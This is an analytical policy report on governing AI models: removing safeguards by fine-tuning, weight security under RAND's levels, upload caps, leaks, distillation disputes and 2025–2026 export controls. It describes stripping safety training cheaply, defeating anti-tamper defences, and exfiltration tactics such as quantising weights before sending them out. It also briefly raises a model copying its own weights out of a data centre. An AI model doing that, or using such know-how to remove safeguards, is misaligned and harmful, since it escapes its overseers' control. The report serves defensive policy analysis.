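
An offline model's refusals give limited protection against dangerous requests, because a refusal on a home computer alerts nobody and the user can keep rewording the request for as long as they like.

The user can also fine-tune the refusals away, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews evidence that this is easy. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Sokhansanj reports that such changes did little damage to the models' other abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too, so some users remove them by accident.

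Most people who want an unrestricted model can download one that someone else has altered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. A skilled team has to do this only once for a given model, and then anyone can use the result.

Sokhansanj tried a few unsafe prompts on hosted and local models in May 2025. The hosted models refused requests for false election information, except for one French service that complied for the United States but not for France. The local models generally complied, including unaltered ones. Most of the local models refused requests for material promoting political violence, but a version of Qwen3 with its safeguards removed complied. Sokhansanj does not present this as a rigorous test, but it suggests that some released models do not reliably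 refuse requests on some subjects even before anyone tampers with them.

Developers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, with limited success. They often report that a model withstands thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but outside testers have defeated the best defences with several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat even a model that withstood thousands of steps. Researchers have also removed the protections from a closed model through its provider's own fine-tuning service, though in that case the provider can check the training data and withdraw the altered model.

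### Do AI rules assume visible data centres?

Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer, argues that AI laws rest on a seldom-stated assumption that AI runs in data centres belonging to identifiable companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and both the EU and China require labels on AI-generated content. If someone adapts a model elsewhere and then runs it on a personal computer in the EU, European regulators will probably never know. China's internet controls can block a foreign AI service, but a user who downloads a model once, or carries it across the border on a disk, can then run it without the internet. To check whether a local model has safeguards or labels its output, officials would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights.

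He is right about one person with one machine. His argument is weaker for much other use, including the many open-weight models that run on other people's computers. Even among the Ollama machines that SentinelLABS found, 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which have customer and billing records. The scan covered only machines open to the internet, so the proportion for all self-run models could be quite different. Nobody has measured how much AI use is offline, partly because it is hard to observe.

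AI agents also need services outside the machine they run on. An agent that sends fraudulent emails needs a mail server, and one that breaks into a company has to send traffic to the company's network. The businesses that run those systems can log what the agent does, wherever its weights are. But the logs may point to the wrong person. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can send requests to strangers' unprotected Ollama machines, so that malicious traffic seems to come from an ordinary household.

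Large operations leave more evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections, checks on the records of companies that supply data centres, and protection for whistleblowers. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip cluster needs about one repair visit a year. A secret network of 130 clusters would therefore keep one or two technicians busy full time, and electricians and building staff might also notice the equipment. The largest open-weight models need costly hardware, so their heavy users are also more likely to be organisations that leave such records.

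The assumption also matters less for rules that apply before release. Sokhansanj accepts that training the most advanced models may still require huge data centres. A regulator can find the company that owns one and require tests before the company publishes the weights, even if the regulator will never see how most people use them. Only rules that depend on watching each use, such as a requirement to label every output, fail.

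Sokhansanj's own proposals are mostly voluntary. They include community standards for labelling AI content, oversight of open-source projects, and legal protection for developers who act responsibly. He also proposes safety software that users could install around a local model and configure or switch off. A therapist might use it to block answers that could harm a patient, but an attacker would leave it off. He acknowledges that evidence about misuse of local models is limited because such misuse is hard to trace. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

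### The privacy cost of monitoring every device

A government could try to monitor offline use by requiring monitoring software on every computer able to run a capable model. The software would have to recognise weights under any file name and resist removal by the computer's owner. An offline computer could not send reports, so the law would have to require computers to connect regularly or to store a record for inspectors to read later. That record could include the medical, legal and political questions that many people use local models to keep private. Someone planning a crime could use an older computer without the software.

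False alarms would be a serious problem even with a very good detector. Suppose 100 million people's computers ran software that flagged 99% of users who were planning harm and 1% of everyone else. If 1,000 users were planning harm, the software would flag 990 of them and about a million innocent people.

Sacramento's search for cannabis growers used much less intrusive data and still ran into this problem. For about a decade, the utility searched its customers' electricity records and gave police more than 33,000 tips, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high use. Police often found fish tanks, medical devices or people mining cryptocurrency, according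 to Reason. The threshold for high use also fell, from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to the 3.8 kW that Parshall cites, which is about 2,800 kWh a month.

In November 2025 EFF, which represented the petitioners, announced that a California judge had ordered the programme to end. The court found that it broke a state law that bars utilities from disclosing customers' electricity data, with narrow exceptions. Parshall notes that US search law protects businesses less strongly than homes, so monitoring large commercial loads would face fewer legal obstacles. But it would not detect someone running a model on a home computer. Police can search that computer with a warrant once evidence from outside the machine has led them to its owner, and this intrudes far less on everyone else's privacy than monitoring home electricity use.

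## Keeping weights from being stolen or leaked

A model running offline is so hard to find that a developer who wants to keep control of it has to prevent the first copy from being stolen or leaked. Securing the weights is the only control that takes effect before a copy gets out, and it works only for closed models.

A thief who gets the weights avoids the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its layers fit together. The architecture is a much smaller secret that many employees know, and the weights themselves may reveal it.

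### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary that AI companies and governments now use for this problem comes from the same report. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, including tricking staff out of passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and sets a security level (SL) for each class.

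| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access rules, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No direct reading of the weights, two independent layers of defence |
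| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight layers |

A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. The higher levels need more layers because states collect software flaws that nobody else knows about, and any one layer may contain such a flaw.

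Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on an old server.

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much less reliable than a claim to have reached SL2. The levels also don't specify how much security a particular model needs, which depends on what someone could do with it.

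### Few people, few copies, and encryption

The simplest defence is to store weights in fewer places. Researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expects companies to increasingly restrict weights to data centres.

At SL3, even staff who work with the weights cannot normally open the file. They use software that returns only the model's answers or other limited results. This software needs careful design, because even with a function that returns only one weight at a time, an employee could rebuild the whole model by calling it billions of times.

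RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights, with a cap on what the code can output. At most 50 should work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some experts wanted much lower numbers, and others thought such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. These limits would hinder research, since popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights.

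Companies can also watch for signs of theft among the people who still have access. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Companies can also leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and raise an alarm if anyone opens it, though many experts doubt that this works.

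Encryption makes a stolen file useless unless the thief also gets the key. Encrypting weights on a disk or on their way between data centres is routine. Protecting them during inference is harder, because the chip computes with the unencrypted weights. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a sealed part of the chip, which even the machine's administrator cannot read. The sealed part creates the key itself and never releases it.

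The experts overwhelmingly saw confidential computing as the next important step. But in mid-2024, the versions available for AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the hardware, so the hardware still needed guards and locked rooms. A stricter design would bind the weights to particular chips, so that a stolen copy would not run on any others.

### Limits on outgoing data

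Model weights are much larger than most secrets that companies protect. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes (TB) even at 4 bits per weight. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) therefore proposes capping the total amount of data that can leave the servers. Even an attacker who had taken over every server could then send the weights out only as fast as the cap allowed.

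Time to copy in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

Sending a 1.4 TB file out of a network takes about three hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 130 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice the transfer.

However, a thief does not have to take the whole file. If the developer stores a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the thief could quantise it to fewer bits on the developer's servers before sending it out, and could perhaps leave some of it behind. RAND warns that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

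| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full 16-bit file | 5.6 TB | 12 hours | 519 days |
| A 4-bit copy | 1.4 TB | 3 hours | 130 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 350 GB | 47 minutes | 32 days |

RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its stored size, and preferably less. The quarter copy in the table is a sixteenth of the stored size. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) finds substantial redundancy in the weights of current models, so ordinary compression can shrink the file further without changing any weights.

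The cap on outgoing data has to be high enough to let answers reach customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is also about 1 TB. Even if the cap were only just high enough for customers, a thief who took over the whole connection could therefore steal the model in about a day.

A reader of the post objected that someone would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. A careful thief would avoid this by using only the spare capacity. If the cap were 10% above normal traffic, stealing a 1 TB model would take ten days. The weights' security depends on how much spare capacity the company allows for busy periods and how quickly its staff spot unusual traffic.

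RAND suggests far tighter limits. At SL4, hardware such as a deliberately slow cable should limit all outgoing data each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. That is 50 GB a year for a 1 TB model, and a service sending 1 TB a day would reach that limit in 72 minutes. A tight cap therefore seems to suit a research cluster, whose staff need little output, much better than a busy public service. The experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

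Compressing the customers' text would allow a lower cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to predict each next token of an answer. A token with a high predicted probability needs very few bits, and a receiver with the same small model can reconstruct the text exactly. With models tuned to the topic, real chatbot answers shrank to about a tenth of their size. That would allow a cap ten times lower and raise the estimate from one day to ten.

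In a more extreme test, the researchers had a weaker model outside the protected servers attempt a problem, ask a stronger model inside ten yes-or-no questions, and then revise its answer. Only ten bits had to leave the servers, one for each reply, compared with about 18,000 for a typical full answer to a competition mathematics problem. The method closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests but only 7% to 38% on harder ones, so it is not ready for customers.

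A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so SL3 also includes regular searches for unauthorised devices. A model might also try to copy its own weights out of a data centre, and the cap would slow it down.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures, including more than 100 controls, that the company introduced when it released Claude Opus 4. Level 3 is on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved programs. About 5% of the staff worked on security or closely related jobs.

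Anthropic also began limiting outgoing data, which it described as the most experimental of the measures. The limits were still preliminary in May 2025. Anthropic said they had already forced its staff to work out what data was leaving its systems. It expected to eventually lower the limits enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also raised the possibility of moving weights to networks with no outside connection.

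The standard aims to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It does not cover states that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so the standard is not equivalent to SL3, although the two-person rule clearly addresses the danger from insiders.

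Anthropic said it left out the most capable attackers because further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning is about weapons, but a state might steal a leading model simply because it is valuable. Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but the published account is the company's own.

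### The LLaMA leak

By mid-2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, Meta's LLaMA, and arguably a second. LLaMA leaked without any known break-in at Meta.

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the forum 4chan. Another person then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save the company bandwidth.

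Meta sent takedown requests to websites that helped people get the files, but the weights kept spreading over BitTorrent, which has no central server. Within days, people were running the smallest version on ordinary computers with Gerganov's llama.cpp. Meta never regained control of the model, and in July 2023 it published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Takedown requests might have worked better against a larger model. LLaMA's smallest version could run without a data centre, but NTIA points out that people are more likely to run large or heavily used models in commercial data centres, whose owners can respond to a legal request.

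In the second case, a quantised copy of one of Mistral's models appeared on Hugging Face in January 2024, and the company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Better security at Mistral's own data centres would not have prevented the leak, because the customer already had a copy.

These two cases became public because the leakers shared the files openly, which a government stealing weights for its own advantage would not do. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the number of known leaks is weak evidence of how many thefts have occurred.

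### Distillation

A competitor can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor needs only customer accounts to distil someone else's hosted model, so guarding the weights does not prevent it.

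In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. It said the developers had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between such campaigns and standard industry practice is unclear.

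The dispute grew in July. In *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 and of setting up an internal platform for distilling American models. Proposals to restrict Chinese models in the United States followed.

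China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI industry had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Moonshot's Randy Xia disputed the accusation by noting that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Moonshot would have had to study, distil, train and release a leading model in 15 days, which he joked would be a world record. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, said the claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

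If Xia's dates are right, Moonshot almost certainly didn't build K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It could still have done a short final round of fine-tuning on those answers, or used older Claude models, which the February accusation was about. Anthropic's February figures are more specific than the White House's claim, but outsiders cannot check them without the account records. A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much those exchanges improved the three companies' models.

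If each of the 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens in the first and longest stage of training, so distillation on this scale could not have replaced that stage. It could matter much more at the end of training, when a developer takes a model that already knows a great deal and teaches it to reason, write software or use tools.

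In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that distillation can transfer much of a particular skill from a large model to a smaller one. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated with its own, much larger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. Competition mathematics suits distillation well because a developer can check the answers and keep only the correct ones. DeepSeek also had R1's full written reasoning, which many hosted services hide or summarise. The result therefore does not show that distillation can reproduce everything a leading model can do.

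Limits on outgoing data offer little protection here, because the answers are ordinary traffic. At 2 bytes per token, 16 billion tokens come to 32 GB, or about 46 minutes of output for a service that sends 1 TB a day. RAND recommends limiting how much each account can ask and looking for unusual patterns across all accounts, since each of several thousand accounts may look normal by itself. A provider that finds a campaign can close the accounts, but the people running it keep the answers they have already collected.

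A developer's training methods are harder to contain than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five-level approach to these methods, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can reveal part of a method in a brief conversation, and a visitor can see part of one on a screen. A rival who learns a method this way still has to pay for the chips and the training.

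## Export licences for weights and for access to models

A developer may choose to sell a copy of its weights to a foreign customer, keep one in an overseas data centre or let a foreign engineer work on the file. Security against theft does not prevent this, but a government that sees a danger in it can require the developer to get a licence first. Licences bind only companies that the government can find and punish. Most experience with applying them to AI models comes from the United States.

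### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the system. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and gives each a classification number. An exporter looks up the number, checks whether the destination requires a licence and whether an exception applies, and applies to BIS for a licence if one is needed. Even an unlisted item can need a licence if the buyer is on a blacklist or plans a forbidden use, such as a weapons programme.

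If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an employee who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, US rules treat the release as an export to the employee's home country, even if nothing crosses a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An Indian engineer on a work visa may therefore need a licence to open a file that an American colleague can open freely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology under these rules.

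BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

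The export rules do not cover unclassified technology or software that is already published. The regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, defines it as "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a guidance page from a US national laboratory, lists posting on a public website as one way to publish.

This exclusion is why open-weight models escape export control. Suppose an American company has a closed model whose weights are on the control list.

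| What happens | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| The company copies the weights to a server in Brazil | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| A Brazilian engineer on a US work visa opens the weights in California | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A customer in Brazil sends the hosted model a prompt | Not under BIS's older opinions, but Commerce demanded one in June 2026 |
| The company posts the weights for anyone to download | No, because they are then published |
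| Someone in Brazil passes the posted weights to a friend in another country | No, for the same reason |

Some open-weight models have licences that limit redistribution. Because the definition refers to further dissemination, it is less clear whether it covers a file that anyone may download but not pass on.

BIS could also narrow the exclusion. The regulation already makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files used to 3D-print gun frames, which stay controlled even after someone posts them. A similar exception for weights could make it illegal for an American company to publish a powerful model without a licence. It would not recover copies already downloaded, and it would invite a challenge on free-speech grounds because it is unclear whether weights are speech, as Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

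### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Biden administration first added model weights to the export control list on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) summarises the rule, which also restricted chips. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is over thirty times the compute OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, and it would take one H100 chip about 8,000 years at 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model.

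The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the reasons for controlling weights. Officials expected better models to help people without special training make chemical or biological weapons, and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also wanted friendly countries to benefit from American AI, so companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move controlled weights to most of the world without a licence, but not to countries under a US arms embargo.

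The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) made that freedom conditional on how the company stored the weights. The company had to keep them on machines that held no other organisation's data and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to those machines. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only answers prompts. For a 1.4 TB model, this applied to any connection faster than about 0.7 megabits per second. RAND had proposed this kind of limit as a security measure, and the rule made it a legal condition of export.

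The rule also covered some weights made abroad. If a foreign developer trained a large closed model on controlled American chips, its weights needed a US licence too. A controlled model remained controlled even if it was fine-tuned or quantised abroad.

BIS did not control the export of published weights. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives the practical reason that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. The guidelines for approved foreign data centres also stated that they did not prevent a company from deliberately publishing its weights. A company could therefore need a licence to send a model to one foreign customer but not to publish it.

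This is less perverse in practice than it sounds. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model seldom gives it away to avoid paperwork, and the rule was aimed at sales, transfers and poorly guarded copies.

The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training had passed the threshold. Requiring a licence for such a model would have protected little, because foreign buyers could download a better one for free. But the exemption let foreign developers loosen American controls by publishing strong models. If officials had judged power by test scores, closed models would have become exempt as open-weight models caught up, which takes three to seven months by the 2026 estimates.

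Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS, under the Trump administration, said it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the control on weights never took practical effect.

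In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, published a post contrasting the new administration's support for open-weight models with the previous year's talk of a ban. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) interpreted the post as opposition to export controls on these models. Ten months later, the administration imposed a much broader restriction on two closed models.

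### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Within hours, the company had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

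Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A filter based on internet addresses, which give only a rough location, would admit a French student in Boston and block an American in Paris. Checking is harder still with business customers, because Anthropic would see only the customer's account and not which employee made a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns these customers that a model may be running inside internal tools, customer services and automated agents, any of which could pass a foreign employee's request to it.

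Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports very different accounts of the danger from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Anthropic. Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon operable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known.

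Anthropic later tested the claim on other models. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, foreigners could still get almost everything the order denied them by using other models. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had little to compare with the company's account.

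On 26 June, a second letter from the government let listed trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked programmers' harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards for testing, and computing power to run the tests. A developer that hosts its model can make such concessions because it can still change the product.

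The dates also affect Moonshot's defence against the charge that it distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot's Randy Xia counted 15 days between the two releases, starting from 1 July, when Fable 5 became available again. The gap is 37 days from Fable 5's original release on 9 June, although the model was unavailable for about half of that time.

### Was access an export?

Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June. It relies on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and on a rule about items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their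 country or purpose.

The larger dispute is over what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers but not ordinary users. The company might need some of those researchers to fix the problem that worried the government.

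The argument for controlling outputs relies on the legal definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A working plan for a controlled cyber weapon might qualify, and sending it to a user abroad would clearly release it. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter required a licence for the models and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help to build. Most answers from a general-purpose model are unrelated to weapons.

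Commerce had long held that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. BIS also said in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. Someone who prompts Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Even the 2025 rule's guidelines allowed foreign data centres to offer remote access to AI models.

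In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items covered by its rules. The House seems to have shared the understanding that BIS did not already have this power.

Commerce could answer that giving a competitor access to a model in effect hands over the technology, because the competitor can distil the model. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

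The comparison is imperfect because distillation is quite common. But distillation requires a huge number of answers from the model, so it would justify a rule against bulk use much better than a ban on all foreign users.

The critics have the stronger case on the law as it stood. Rozenshtein called the government's legal theory plausible, but he was writing the day before the letter became public, and he too doubted that remote use is an export. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later, but this did not settle whether it could issue another.

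Other legal routes would have had their own difficulties. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the worrying abilities in technical terms and publish a temporary control on every model that has them. Developers would then at least know which models were controlled. Officials can also ask developers to restrict access. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

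### Withdrawing a hosted model and a downloaded one

The June order shows how fast a government can remove a hosted model. A single letter to the company ended access to a model that, by the company's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. The order was also crude, because American hospitals and software companies lost access too. Export rules suit a single delivery to a known buyer, as a commentary in Tech Policy Press notes, but fit poorly with a service that anyone can use at any time.

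The same letter would have achieved far less if Anthropic had published the weights. Fable 5 had been out for three days, long enough for about 300,000 downloads at the rate people were downloading gpt-oss-120b in August 2026. All of those copies would have kept working. The export rules also would not have covered the published weights, so the government would have needed another law even to make Anthropic take down its download page.

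Kimi K3 came out two weeks after Fable 5's return and prompted this kind of search for other laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions can stop American companies from dealing with Moonshot, but not switch off a copy of Kimi K3 in Texas. US export licences are irrelevant because the model comes from China.

### China's draft

Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models, so China's export rules could affect future releases more than American rules do. On 16 October 2026, China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export would need a licence. The draft exempts services, so foreign customers could keep using Chinese hosted models without a licence. It also exempts technology that is already public. Exports of open-source technology would go through a registration system until a simplified licensing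 procedure is in place. The public had until 15 November to comment.

China and the United States would thus both leave published weights uncontrolled, but they differ on control before publication. Under US rules, a developer can publish a model without a licence, and publication ends the control. A simplified licence for open-source exports, if it covers the first posting of a model's weights, would let Chinese officials examine the model while the developer still had the only copy, and they could refuse permission or ask for changes.

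How strict this would be depends on what officials look for. China gains influence when foreign companies build on its models, which may be one reason to keep the procedure simple. Officials might care more about protecting valuable technology than about misuse abroad. The exemption for services is the opposite of the American approach in June, when Commerce mainly restricted access to a service.

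### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish. The American and Chinese cases suggest some of these. Licensing can cover the delivery of closed weights to a foreign partner or data centre, as the 2025 rule tried to do. It could cover publication if the United States narrowed its exclusion or China applies its draft that way. It can also be used to cut off a hosted service, though the legal basis is weak. Chip controls apply before a developer trains the model.

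All of these measures depend on a company still being able to withhold the weights or access to the model. A licence requirement for weights that are already public would mostly stop law-abiding people from sending files that the recipient can download anyway.

Cremean concludes that export controls on AI software have limited effect even before the software is published, and that any future ones should be narrow. The 2018 Act tells officials to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether it would limit the technology's spread abroad. Evidence from 2026 supports her on foreign development, since Chinese laboratories were publishing models only months behind the best American ones. Her argument is weaker for a single closed model that is well ahead of the rest, because foreign buyers have no equal substitute.

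Export controls also don't prevent misuse at home, because an American criminal needs no export licence to use an American model. According to an article in Just Security on open models, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. That objection applies if each foreign recipient needs a licence. A one-off review before publication would leave downloads open to all, but officials would have to block the release entirely if they found the model too dangerous.

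CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage customers to switch suppliers and lead other countries to develop their own technology, even if it is worse. Sakana advertised freedom from export controls after the June order, which is an early sign of this shift but does not show how many customers moved. The shift is likely to be larger when a government acts without warning, because customers abroad cannot tell which model it will cut off next.

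A commentary in Lawfare rejects the idea that the United States can stay ahead in AI by keeping its best models from rivals. A more moderate article in Just Security argues that export controls may slow rivals but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases spread new techniques around the world.

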